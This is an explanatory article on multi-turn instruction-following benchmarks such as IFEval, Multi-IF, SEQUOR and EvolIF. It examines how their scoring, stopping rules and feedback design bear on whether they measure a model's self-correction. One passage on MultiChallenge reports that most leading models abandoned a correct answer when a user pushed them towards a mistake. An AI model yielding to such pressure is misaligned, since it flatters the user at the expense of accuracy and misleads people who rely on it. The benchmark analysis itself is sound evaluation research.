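# Self-correction and instruction-following tests that allow one attempt per turn

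## Constraints, turns and attempts

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce an answer that meets a user's stated requirements, such as keeping a summary under 200 words or replying in French. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In recent years, many benchmarks have expanded from single requests to whole conversations. In many of these, the model answers each message once, and the user then moves on to the next request even if the answer was bad. Such tests measure how often a model gets things right without help, but not whether it can repair a bad answer after hearing what was wrong with it. Other benchmarks measure that ability by sending failed answers back to the model.

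Suppose a user asks for a story of at most 400 words that contains the words "wolf", "superman" and "Meeseeks". The model writes 410 words and includes "superman" and "Meeseeks" but leaves out "wolf". This example adapts one from *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark called Meeseeks. The user in the original asks for a story "in 400 words"; "at most" makes it clear that a shorter story is acceptable.

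The request has four constraints. A constraint is one checkable requirement on an answer, so the length limit counts as one and each keyword counts separately. The story meets two constraints and breaks the other two.

### How a checker reaches its verdict

A checker is whatever determines whether an answer meets a constraint, and the simplest kind is a short program. For the story, this program would count the words, compare the total with 400, and search the text three times.

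This style of testing goes back to Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types, such as including or avoiding keywords, writing a certain number of words or paragraphs, or replying entirely in lower case. They chose constraints that a program could verify because they distrusted both human raters and judging models. Human raters are slow and expensive, and another team can't easily reproduce their verdicts. A judging model, a second language model that grades the first, is only as reliable as its interpretation of the answer.

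Programs can also misjudge answers. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model bolds the sentence about the cake, the added asterisks make a plain search for the phrase fail, though any person would accept the answer. So they report a loose score beside the strict one. For the loose score, the program removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The answer passes if any of the eight resulting versions passes, including the unchanged one. This prevents a chatty opening line from making a good answer fail, but it also lets some real failures pass. If the last line of the 410-word story has ten words or more, the program can delete it, count 400 or fewer, and pass the story. Zhou and colleagues knew about this problem with word counts and treat the loose score as a supplement.

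There is also a choice about what to count. One can count constraints, in which case the story scores two out of four. Or one can count only answers that meet every constraint, in which case it scores nothing. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, write the second rule as a product:

pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

Here k is the number of constraints, and each v is 1 if the answer meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. For the story this gives 0 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. The full-pass rate is the share of tasks for which this product is 1. It is called "prompt-level accuracy" in IFEval and "utility rate" in the Meeseeks papers.

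The two counts can differ widely. In IFEval's original results, GPT-4 met 83.57% of the individual constraints but fully passed 76.89% of the prompts. The weaker PaLM 2 S met 55.76% of the constraints and fully passed 43.07% of the prompts. Part of the gap is arithmetic. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the story's four constraints, it would meet all four only about 66% of the time. Real constraints aren't independent, since cutting ten words may also remove the wolf, but adding constraints still lowers the full-pass rate. Those scores are from 2023, and leading models now come close to the maximum on IFEval. ComplexIF is harder. Its program-checked tasks combine up to three constraints, stated over conversations of four to ten user messages, and the best of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested fully passed 48.4% of them.

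A program can't check whether a story is funny or suits a nine-year-old, so a benchmark with constraints like these needs a judging model, and the score depends partly on the judge. Xu and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges and found that switching judges changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors more directly. They had strong models write pairs of answers, one meant to obey a constraint and one meant to break it, and then asked four candidate judges which was which. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, caught 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers meant to comply. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because a model told to comply can fail and the researchers checked only a subset of the pairs by hand. Wrongly rejecting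 an answer costs the model a point in a test without retries, but sends a good answer back for repair in a test that allows them.

### More requirements, or more attempts

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. After the story fails, the next turn depends on the kind of test.

In a test that allows one attempt per turn, the user's next message might be "Now write a sequel set in winter, without using any commas." The checker has recorded that the first story failed, but nobody tells the model, which goes on to the new request with the faulty story still in the conversation. Some tests keep the old constraints in force, so the sequel also needs a wolf. Even then, the model is applying a larger set of constraints to a new piece of writing, and the first story remains uncorrected.

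In a retry test, the user might write: "The story has 410 words and the limit was 400. The word 'wolf' is missing. Please write it again." An attempt is one answer to a given set of constraints, so the model's reply to this message is a second attempt at the same set. In a retry test, a round is one attempt and its check.

Researchers describe both designs as "multi-turn". SEQUOR is a clear example of the first. A simulated user asks the model 50 everyday questions, one per turn, while constraints on the form or style of the answers stay in place, accumulate or replace one another. A turn counts as a success only if the answer meets every constraint then in force. Canaverde and colleagues prepared the user's messages in advance, and a judging model grades each reply separately, so the user never tells the model that an earlier answer failed.

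The second meaning of "turn" applies to UFO, a training method that *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on training models over several turns, uses as a comparison. The model works on the same problem repeatedly, and after each wrong answer it receives a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again". Five turns in this setup are up to five attempts at one question, whereas fifty turns in SEQUOR are fifty questions with one attempt at each. The Meeseeks papers also use the second meaning, so the results that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Meeseeks* after 20 turns of feedback come from 20 rounds on the same task.

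To interpret "accuracy at turn five," a reader needs to know which kind of test produced it. If each turn adds constraints, the fifth turn is often harder than the first because the model has more to satisfy and more conversation to keep track of. If each turn is another attempt at the same task, the model has four reports of failure to work with by the fifth turn.

*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), separates static tests, in which the conversation is fixed in advance, from interactive ones, in which the next message depends on what the model just wrote. This is similar to the distinction between tests with and without retries, but isn't quite the same. A retry test that reports particular faults has to be interactive, since nobody can write "the word 'wolf' is missing" before seeing the story. But an interactive test need not allow retries, because a simulated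 user can react to the content of each answer and ask a follow-up question without ever mentioning that the answer broke a rule.

A long conversation may contain only one attempt by the model being tested. In ComplexIF, another model wrote all the earlier replies when the researchers built the benchmark, so the tested model writes only the last reply, even in a ten-turn conversation.

### Prompted and unprompted self-correction

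Self-correction is a model's repair of its own faulty answer. Researchers differ on how much help the model can receive for the term to apply. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found a strict usage, in which the model refines its answer alone, and a broader one that also allows feedback from outside tools or knowledge. The broader usage includes quite different tasks, such as rereading a story and noticing that the required word "wolf" is missing, and adding the word after being told it is missing.

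It therefore helps to distinguish prompted from unprompted self-correction. Self-correction is prompted if something outside the model, whether a user, a program or a judging model, reports the fault, and unprompted otherwise. "Incorrect, please try again" only just counts as prompting, because the model learns that a fault exists but still has to find it. If the user sends "Please check your answer" after every answer, right or wrong, the message doesn't indicate a fault, so any repair that follows is unprompted. If the user sends it only after failures, it does indicate a fault, so the repair is prompted.

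Telling a model which requirements it missed makes a large difference, at least for models from 2025. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 hard problems and graded the answers against checklists. When the models had to improve their answers without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns and finished at around 31%. When the next message listed the checklist items an answer had failed, most large models passed 90% by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. These guided scores somewhat overstate the models' ability to correct their answers, because the checklist isn't part of the opening question and the feedback therefore reveals what the grader was looking for. In the story example, the user has stated every constraint at the start, so reporting the missing wolf reveals no new requirement. Kamoi and colleagues had similarly concluded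 from earlier studies that correction works where reliable outside feedback is available, but they found no convincing evidence that a model can correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone.

Unprompted repair can also happen before the user sees anything. A model that reasons at length before replying may draft the story, count 410 words, cut a sentence and return 395. A one-attempt-per-turn test gives full credit for this, but the score doesn't show whether the model fixed a bad draft or wrote a good one straight away. Xu and colleagues found that switching on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on their program-checked tasks. Some of that gain may come from hidden repair, though better planning would raise the score in the same way. A test with one attempt per turn therefore allows some self-correction, but it includes no report of the fault and no second answer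 to score.

### The criticism

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues argued that existing benchmarks either stop after one turn or add new requirements at every turn, without letting the model correct an earlier answer. They said that Parrot, Multi-IF and StructFlowBench allow only one attempt per turn and so do not test the model's ability to correct itself. Their alternative, Meeseeks, returns a failed answer to the model with a list of its faults so it can try again.

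They base their case partly on the claim that users typically keep giving feedback until the answer meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues report that about 10% of 159,134 user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some kind of refinement. Such requests are common enough to be worth testing, but the figure doesn't show that users normally persist until they succeed. Many presumably give up or fix the answer themselves.

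The description of the three works comes from researchers who were presenting an alternative, so anyone relying on it should check it against each work's procedure. *Parrot* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is mainly a method and a dataset for training models. Its accompanying test, MT-Bench++, has 80 conversations of eight questions each. Annotators wrote the follow-up questions in advance, and GPT-4 grades the quality of every answer from 1 to 10. Because the test has no list of stated constraints, it's hard to say what would count as a failed attempt. Multi-IF fits the description better, since it extends IFEval's prompts to three turns. StructFlowBench labels how each turn relates to earlier ones, and its "refinement" label might mean a request to repair a faulty answer or just a new demand on a good one.

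## Checking whether a benchmark leaves room for correction

Labels such as "multi-turn" and "refinement" don't settle whether a model ever gets to repair a bad answer. The surest way to find out is to follow one failed answer through the benchmark. Suppose the model has just returned the 410-word story without a wolf. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about what happens next:

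1. Who wrote the assistant's earlier replies, the tested model or somebody else?
2. Does the user's next message depend on whether the answer failed?
3. Does the checker test old constraints again on later answers?
4. What ends the conversation?
5. Which answers count towards the score?

Many benchmarks supply the earlier replies as fixed text, so that every model gets the same conversation. This makes the comparison fairer, but the tested model did not write the faulty story in the history, so it has no mistake of its own to correct.

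You can check whether the user reacts by looking at what goes into the user's messages. If the inputs include neither the model's answer nor the checker's verdict, the user can't be reacting to a failure. Scripted complaints are easy to mistake for reactions, because a script can send a message like "that was too long" whatever the length of the model's answer.

Rechecking earlier constraints matters because a model may fix a mistake without being prompted. If the sequel must also include the word "wolf" and the checker looks for it, the results will show that the model left it out once and then included it. A checker that tests only the newest request will miss this improvement. It will also miss regressions, where the model meets a constraint in one answer and breaks it in a later one.

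A retry test usually stops when an answer passes or the attempts run out, while a fixed-length conversation continues however the model answers. Some tests stop after repeated failures, so stronger models get more turns than weaker ones. If a test scores only the last answer, there is no earlier score to show whether the model improved.

### Scripted complaints in StructFlowBench

Wang and colleagues were right that MT-Bench++, Parrot's test, allows one attempt per turn. Annotators wrote its questions in advance, so a bad answer can't change what the user asks next. The model's earlier answers stay in the history, but if one answer gets a 4 out of 10 and the next gets a 9, the model may have improved or the next question may have been easier.

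StructFlowBench takes longer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StructFlowBench*, sort the ways in which a turn can relate to earlier ones into six types:

- Follow-up: the user builds on the previous turn.
- Refinement: the user changes or clarifies the previous request to get a better answer.
- Recall: the user goes back to something from two or more turns ago.
- Expansion: the user introduces a theme and explores its subtopics over several turns.
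- Summary: the user asks the model to pull several earlier turns together.
- Unrelatedness: the user starts a new subject.

Refinement comes closest to correction. Li and colleagues write that it usually reflects dissatisfaction with the previous answer. One of their examples looks just like a retry when read on its own: the user complains that the last response "didn't focus enough on the core components" and asks the model to address this.

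GPT-4o wrote both sides of each conversation. It first drafted a plan from a template, which might specify that turn 3 refines turn 2, and then wrote every turn, including the assistant's replies. The user's dissatisfaction was therefore planned before there was any answer to complain about. To test a model, Li and colleagues give it this script up to a certain turn and ask for the next reply. They call the script the "golden context" and use it to keep the history identical for every model. Because the tested model's own replies never enter the history, the user's complaints are always about GPT-4o's replies, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they are fair.

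In these turns the model has to repair another model's text, which is a useful skill to measure, but it gets only one try. The 13 models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.59 and 0.80 on refinement, which was every model's lowest score among the five relations that have one (unrelatedness doesn't). The scores come from a checklist item for which GPT-4o judges, yes or no, whether the new turn is a refinement of the previous one, so they aren't repair rates. Whether the reply fixed the fault that the user named is a separate item, if the checklist includes it at all.

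Old constraints get little protection. GPT-4o draws each turn's checklist from the user's current message, so a word limit from an earlier message has no item of its own. One of Li and colleagues' failure cases shows why this matters. A user asks for a 200-word summary of a climate report and gets 197 words. The user then asks for more specific policy recommendations and a cost-benefit analysis, and the new version has 217 words. Li and colleagues blame this kind of forgetting for the low refinement scores. It's a clear regression, but it can only affect the score through the judge's general verdict on whether the turn is a refinement. (The example labels both answers as Qwen2.5-14B's, which doesn't fit a history written by GPT-4o. Someone would have to look at the code to resolve this.)

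A benchmark's own documentation is a safer source for such details than a competitor's comparison table. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists StructFlowBench as a test that doesn't assess the reply at every turn. Li and colleagues, who built StructFlowBench, list it as one that does, and their count of 1,775 constraints across 643 turns supports this.

### One final answer in MultiChallenge

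*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses 273 conversations of up to ten turns, and the tested model writes only the last reply. To build the conversations, the researchers had one model play the user, another play the assistant, and a third plan how to make the assistant fail. The planner revised its strategy after each reply and saved the conversation once the assistant failed. Human editors then reworked the text. The simulated user therefore reacted to the assistant only while the benchmark was being built, and the models that take the test receive the finished text.

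A judging model scores the final reply by answering one yes-or-no question. In one conversation, the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy early on and later asks for dessert recipes, and the judge checks whether any of the recipes contains nuts. With narrow questions like this, its verdicts matched those of human raters about 94% of the time, compared with about 37% when it assessed the reply from the whole conversation.

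In 69 of the conversations, the user gives an instruction in the first message and says that it applies throughout, and the benchmark checks whether the last reply still follows it. Another 41 involve editing a document over several versions, and the user sometimes asks to return to an earlier one. This resembles correction, but the user has changed their mind rather than reported a mistake.

In another 50 conversations, the user pushes the model towards a mistake. For example, the assistant has explained that the next step after connecting an e-reader to wifi is to register it. The user later suggests that all that's left is to choose a book. The model should stick to the earlier answer, but most of the leading models of the time agreed with the user. This matters when designing a retry test, because if every complaint in the test is justified, a model that gives in to all complaints will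 look good at correcting itself.

When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published *MultiChallenge*, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. After a February 2026 update, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Scale AI's leaderboard for the benchmark with 65.67%. That update also changed the judging model and revised the questions for 54 tasks, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Neither score measures correction, because the benchmark scores only one answer per task.

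### The silent user in EvolIF

Jia and colleagues' EvolIF is the most complicated of the five and the only one with a published score for recovery. Its 150 conversations draw on 541 topics, which the researchers made by removing the constraints from IFEval's prompts. They then add new constraints from 12 groups. Programs check nine of these groups, such as length and capitalization, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three (emotion, style and the age of the intended reader).

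At each turn, a random process keeps the current topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one. It then adds, removes or changes constraints on that topic. It uses at most one constraint from each group, which prevents contradictions such as requiring both all capitals and all lower case. Finally, a language model turns the result into a message in the voice of a particular kind of user.

In Jia and colleagues' sample conversation, the user asks for a happy song in support of a new school playground, then asks for the response to begin with the word "kids". Later the user asks for a description of an Indian restaurant, aimed at older readers, then returns to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet points. The reply now has to be happy, start with "kids" and contain exactly 12 bullet points. Each topic keeps its constraints while the user discusses another, and the checker tests them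 again when the user returns to that topic.

A patience counter decides when the conversation ends. It starts at 3, and after each turn t it changes as follows:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ − 1 if the answer breaks any constraint
Pₜ = 3 if the answer meets them all

The conversation stops when P reaches zero, which takes three failures in a row. A success after two failures resets P to 3. Implementations should use the 2026 version of the rule, because an earlier version of the paper, *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), reversed the two conditions, which would end a conversation after three successes.

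Jia and colleagues never state whether the simulated user mentions a failure, but their formulas for writing the messages indicate that it doesn't. The inputs are the topic, the current constraints, the previous constraints if the topic isn't new, and the user's style. They don't include the model's answer or the checker's verdict. The sample conversation fits this, since each message sets a task or changes a requirement and none comments on an answer. Unless the code departs from the paper, a failure affects only the counter, and the model gets no sign of it before the conversation stops.

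### What EvolIF's recovery score measures

Any recovery in EvolIF is therefore unprompted. Jia and colleagues calculate it for each conversation and then average over conversations:

recovery = failed turns followed immediately by a full pass ÷ failed turns followed by any turn

Their other main measure is the share of turns in a conversation that fully pass, again averaged over conversations. They called this "robustness" in the earlier version and "stability" in the later one.

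In a seven-turn conversation that goes pass, fail, fail, pass, fail, fail, fail, the counter reads 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 0. Four of the failures are followed by another turn, and one of those next turns is a pass, so recovery is 25%. Two of the seven turns pass, so robustness is about 29%.

The stopping rule lowers both the recovery and robustness scores. Every conversation it stops ends with three failures, and the first two always count as failures to recover. A model that passes 20 turns in a row and then fails three gets a recovery score of zero, the same as a model that fails its first three turns. Robustness can't exceed (N − 3)/N for a stopped conversation of N turns, so one that lasts six turns can't score above 50%.

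Jia and colleagues' earlier version reports as its headline result that GPT-5 sustained 14 turns with 66.40% robustness. The 14 is the average number of turns per conversation that fully passed (14.09, out of an average of 19.32). Those turns weren't consecutive, and the longest unbroken run of passes averaged 8.80. Robustness was lower than the 72.91% pass rate across all of GPT-5's turns because it gives short and long conversations equal weight, and short ones usually contain a larger share of failures.

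GPT-5's recovery score was 29.09%, the highest of the ten models. Jia and colleagues conclude that the models are generally weak at recovering from errors. Part of the low score comes from the stopping rule, but a rough calculation suggests that there is also a real effect. If q is the chance of failing a turn, and turns are independent, the average wait for three failures in a row is:

(1 − q³) ÷ (q³ × (1 − q))

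With GPT-5's overall failure rate of about 27%, this comes to about 68 turns. Even if every conversation stopped at turn 50, where Jia and colleagues' plots end, the average would be about 36. The real conversations averaged 19 turns. GPT-5's failures therefore came in clusters. One likely reason is that constraints stay in force, so a model that can't meet one will often fail it again on the next turn. Another is that conversations get harder as constraints accumulate.

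A bigger problem is that EvolIF can count a recovery even when the model has corrected nothing. Suppose the model gets the playground song wrong, and the user moves on to the restaurant. If the restaurant description passes, the formula counts a recovery, though the song is still wrong. When the user stays on the same topic, a pass is better evidence of correction, because the model may now be meeting the constraint it broke. Even then, the user may have removed or changed that constraint.

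This weakens one of Jia and colleagues' inferences. They varied the starting patience and found that GPT-5 gained more from extra patience than weaker models did. When the starting patience rose from 1 to 3, its lead over Llama 4 Maverick grew from 5.01 to 11.90 on a measure that adds up the share of constraints met at each turn. They attribute this to "strong self-correction abilities". But a model that passes more turns in general is also more likely to pass the turn after a failure, and so keep the conversation going, whether or not it has corrected anything.

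### Why SEQUOR gives no feedback

SEQUOR, from May 2026, has a simpler design. It contains 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, and the tested model's own replies make up the history. Canaverde and colleagues collected 1,446 constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns", from real conversations and varied how the user introduces them. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the first turn to the last, on average across the 11 models and for the best of them.

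| How the user sets constraints | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, for the whole conversation | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three at the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| One more every ten turns, up to three | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of more than 11%, 40% and 9%, which are close to the best model's results and so understate the typical decline. In the random mixture, only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout, and most of the others were below 60% by turn 50. Most of the 11 models are open-weight and none was the strongest available, so these results shouldn't be used to judge the best models of late 2026.

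When the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41. Canaverde and colleagues describe this as models recovering their initial performance. But the user has cancelled the old rule and the model is starting on a new one, so the recovery isn't self-correction.

Canaverde and colleagues mention Meeseeks and other tests with feedback, and state that SEQUOR neither provides feedback nor lets the model revise a response. They explain in one sentence that they want to know whether models keep following changing constraints "without external guidance". That is a good reply to the criticism that tests like SEQUOR don't measure correction.

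A user who says at the start that every answer must be a single paragraph wants the rule to hold at turn 30 without having to repeat it. If the simulated user complained about a violation at turn 12, the complaint would restate the rule, and turn 13 would then test whether the model follows a fresh reminder rather than an instruction from twelve turns earlier. Weaker models would also get more reminders than stronger ones, so the test would no longer be the same for every model.

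This design makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a person who cared about the rule would probably object or give up long before turn 50. SEQUOR's later scores fit situations where nobody is reading the answers closely, such as when a company's software passes customers' questions to a model under a standing rule about format. For that use, the unaided score is the right one. The criticism applies only when someone takes SEQUOR's scores as evidence of how well a model responds to complaints.

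### Which tests can show a recovery

None of the five tests has a step where the model is told it failed and asked to try again. Only some of them produce results that could show a model recovering by itself.

| Test | Earlier replies | User's reaction to a failure | Old constraints checked again | End of conversation | Answers that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot (MT-Bench++) | Model's own | None | No list of constraints | After eight questions | All, rated 1 to 10 |
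| StructFlowBench | Fixed, by GPT-4o | None, though the script includes complaints | Not as separate items | End of the script, about four turns | All, each on its own |
| MultiChallenge | Fixed, by other models and human editors | None | In some conversations | After the model's one reply | The last |
| EvolIF | Model's own | No comment | Yes, within a topic | Three failures in a row | All |
| SEQUOR | Model's own | None | Yes, until the user replaces them | After 50 turns | All |

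MultiChallenge, StructFlowBench and ComplexIF rule out self-correction between turns because the tested model never sees an earlier answer of its own. In ComplexIF, another model wrote the history. In MT-Bench++, a model could correct an earlier answer without being asked, but the ratings wouldn't show which fault it had corrected.

EvolIF and SEQUOR record some unprompted recovery, but EvolIF's published score combines it with successes on new topics, and SEQUOR's published accuracy is an average that doesn't show which conversations passed. For example, if 140 of 200 conversations pass at turn 12 and 140 pass at turn 13, they could be the same 140, with no recoveries. Or 60 conversations could have recovered while 60 others broke a constraint they had met a turn earlier.

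Anyone with the turn-by-turn verdicts can separate these cases without rerunning the models. They would take each constraint that the model broke at one turn and that still applied, unchanged, at the next, and count how often the model then met it. This would count only constraints the model had already broken, though it still wouldn't measure a second attempt at the same task, since the user has asked for something new.

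## Reading a score that falls from turn to turn

On tests that allow one attempt per turn, scores usually fall as the conversation goes on. It's tempting to call this forgetting, but a model with a perfect memory can produce the same curve. Suppose that each user message adds one constraint, that the earlier ones stay in force, and that the model always has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. Its full-pass rate will be:

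turn 1: 0.9 = 90%
turn 2: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
turn 3: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

The model loses 17 points in three turns, though it is as good at meeting any single constraint as it was at the start.

A reader can check whether this explains a real curve by comparing the full-pass rate with the share of individual constraints that the model meets at each turn. In the example, that share stays at 90%. If it falls in the real results, something else is contributing to the decline. The model may have lost track of an old constraint or be building on an earlier mistake that nobody pointed out, or the constraints may have become harder to meet.

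### Constraints that get harder in company

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the arithmetic on single prompts, which have no earlier conversation for a model to forget. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gave each between one and ten compatible constraints, so the number of constraints changed while the task stayed the same. They tried to predict the full-pass rate by multiplying the success rates of the individual constraints.

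Predictions based on success rates from prompts with only one constraint were off by an average of 21 points for five constraints and 34 points for ten. The errors fell to only 4 and 2 points when each constraint's success rate came from prompts with the same total number of constraints. So multiplying the success rates works well, but some of those rates drop as the number of constraints grows.

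In a companion test on Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines within a character limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Both models received all the rules in one message, but if the same figures came from the first and sixth turns of a conversation, most readers would blame forgetting.

A judging model can hide much of this decline. On the writing tasks with five constraints, the full-pass rate was 57.4% when scored by a program and 81.5% when scored by GPT-4o. With more constraints, the program's figure dropped to 21.3%, but GPT-4o's was still 65.7%. A nearly flat curve may therefore reflect a lenient judge.

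### The falling scores in Multi-IF

In *Multi-IF*, He, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended this style of testing to conversations by adding two more user messages to each of IFEval's English prompts. For each new message, they drew a constraint type at random, such as writing entirely in capital letters, and had Llama 3.1 405B phrase it as a natural request. They used the same model to check for contradictions between turns, and human reviewers then removed contradictory conversations. They also used Llama to translate many of the conversations into seven other languages, and human annotators rewrote about 15% of the translations. The benchmark has 4,501 conversations of three turns each.

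The tested model writes all three replies, and its earlier replies stay in the history. The user never comments on its replies. Programs check each reply against the old constraints as well as the new one. In one conversation, the user asks for a poem about missing classes, written in four marked sections, then asks for the entire response in capital letters. The second reply should be a new version of the same poem, so the model can fix an earlier mistake while rewriting.

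He and colleagues calculate four accuracy scores at each turn:

- Strict instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the model meets.
- Strict conversation-level accuracy is the share of conversations in which it meets every constraint so far.
- Loose instruction-level accuracy and loose conversation-level accuracy are the same two measures with loose checking, as in IFEval.

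The headline score is the average of all four. It fell at every turn for all 14 models, including these five:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.877 | 0.783 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.837 | 0.715 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.725 | 0.570 | 0.496 |

These are old models, but the way the score falls is still instructive. Half of the average consists of conversation-level scores, so the accumulation of constraints pulls it down even if the model forgets nothing. For a rough estimate, suppose that each message carries one constraint, that o1-preview always has an independent 87.7% chance of meeting each one, and that the strict and loose scores are equal. The score at turn 3 would be:

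(0.877 + 0.877³) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.776

On these assumptions, accumulation explains about 10 of the 17 points that o1-preview lost. This is probably an overestimate, because some of IFEval's opening prompts already carry several constraints and real failures tend to cluster. The rest of the decline came from o1-preview meeting a smaller share of the individual constraints at later turns.

The size of the drop also varies by language, which an average across languages hides. Over the three turns, o1-preview's English score fell by 8 points, from 0.856 to 0.773, while its Russian score fell by 30, from 0.835 to 0.531. He and colleagues suspect that models had too little Russian training data. But Russian was only 2 points behind English at the first turn, so probably either the added constraints were unusually hard in Russian or the scoring programs misjudged them in that language. Either would lower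 the average at later turns even if the model forgot no earlier instructions.

### Forgetting and unprompted recovery

He and colleagues also followed individual constraints from one turn to the next, which is the calculation that SEQUOR's published averages don't allow. They define two ratios and report both as percentages:

instruction forgetting ratio = constraints met at one turn but broken at the next ÷ constraints met at the earlier turn

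error correction ratio = constraints broken at one turn but met at the next ÷ constraints broken at the earlier turn

Suppose a model meets 80 of 100 constraints at the first turn. At the second turn, it breaks 8 of those 80 and meets 5 of the 20 it had broken. Its forgetting ratio is 10% and its correction ratio is 25%, but it now meets only 77 of the original constraints. The score falls even though the correction ratio is the higher of the two, because the model had far more successes to lose than failures to fix. If the two ratios stayed constant, the share of old constraints met would settle at:

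correction ratio ÷ (correction ratio + forgetting ratio) = 25 ÷ 35 ≈ 71%

o1-preview and o1-mini had the highest correction ratios, at around 25%. The other models' ratios were lower and similar to one another. Forgetting was generally lower in the stronger models, including the two o1 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Llama 3.1 models. It was highest in the two Gemini 1.5 models. Forgetting was also higher between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3. One possible explanation is that the constraints that models still follow at turn 2 tend to be the easier ones.

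Refusals can be counted as forgetting. When the user in the poem example asked for capital letters, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused, and wrote the refusal in capital letters. This met the new constraint but broke the earlier one about four sections, so it would count as forgetting. He et al. found 357 such refusals. Removing them raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at turn 3 only from 0.540 to 0.550, so refusals explain little of its decline.

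Wang and colleagues' criticism of Multi-IF is right about prompted correction, but Multi-IF's correction ratio does record unprompted recovery on particular constraints. This ratio is better evidence of recovery than EvolIF's recovery score, which can rise because the model did well on a new topic.

A constraint can still go from broken to met by chance. If a model had an independent 80% chance of meeting each constraint at every turn, its correction ratio would be 80%, even though its earlier mistakes had no effect on its later answers.

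Compared with that baseline, 25% is low. At the next turn, o1-preview was much more likely to break a constraint it had just broken than a typical one. Some constraints may be hard for the model every time, or it may copy its faulty text into the next version. A test designer could separate these explanations by presenting the same requests in a single message in a new conversation. If the model still breaks the constraint about as often, the constraint is probably hard, but if it does much better, the earlier conversation is probably hurting its performance.

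He et al. attribute the o1 models' higher correction ratios to their hidden reasoning. That's plausible, but the two models share a developer and differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning. A better test is to compare the same model with reasoning on and off, as was later done for ComplexIF.

### Early mistakes that nobody pointed out

A mistake in the conversation history can do more damage than one failed constraint. In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied this with 168 conversations containing 1,170 user messages. For most messages, they also wrote a single-turn version that put all the necessary context into one prompt. Most of the 11 models they tested did worse in the conversations than on the single-turn versions.

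To find out why, they examined 200 answers from five of the stronger models, choosing ones with especially large gaps between the single-turn and multi-turn scores. They judged that the model had ignored earlier instructions in 99 of these answers, and that accumulated errors from earlier in the conversation had misled it in another 96, or 48%. The remaining five were scoring errors. Because the sample contains only severe failures, the 48% doesn't measure how often early errors mislead models in general.

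In many of the document tasks, the model first picked the wrong paragraph and then carried out later requests on it, so it kept scoring badly even when it did what the latest message asked. A count of failed turns would include several failures from the one original mistake.

Kwan and colleagues then replaced the models' own earlier replies with correct ones. In conversations where each message added a constraint, Mistral-Instruct-7B's average rating rose from 6.58 to 7.38 out of 10. GPT-4's barely changed, from 7.85 to 7.86, presumably because it had made fewer mistakes.

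However, correct replies help both by removing mistakes and by showing the model what a good answer looks like. Another of their experiments helps separate these effects. The models classified a document after seeing earlier documents with correct labels, earlier documents with random labels, or no earlier documents. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly.

| Model | Correct labels | No earlier documents | Random labels |
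|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98 | 93 | 89 |
| Mixtral-Instruct-8x7B | 95 | 88 | 57 |
| Vicuna-13B | 81 | 75 | 45 |

Good examples raised Mixtral's score by 7 points, and bad ones lowered it by 31. With random labels, GPT-4 scored 96% at the fifth turn but 82% at the tenth, so the damage seems to have grown as bad examples accumulated. A history full of random labels is much worse than most real conversations, and all these models are old. But the experiment shows that errors in the history can make a model's later answers worse even when it can easily recall the instructions.

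Models can also hold on to things they should drop. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, from October 2026, covers tasks where the user rejects a proposed change or replaces an original requirement.

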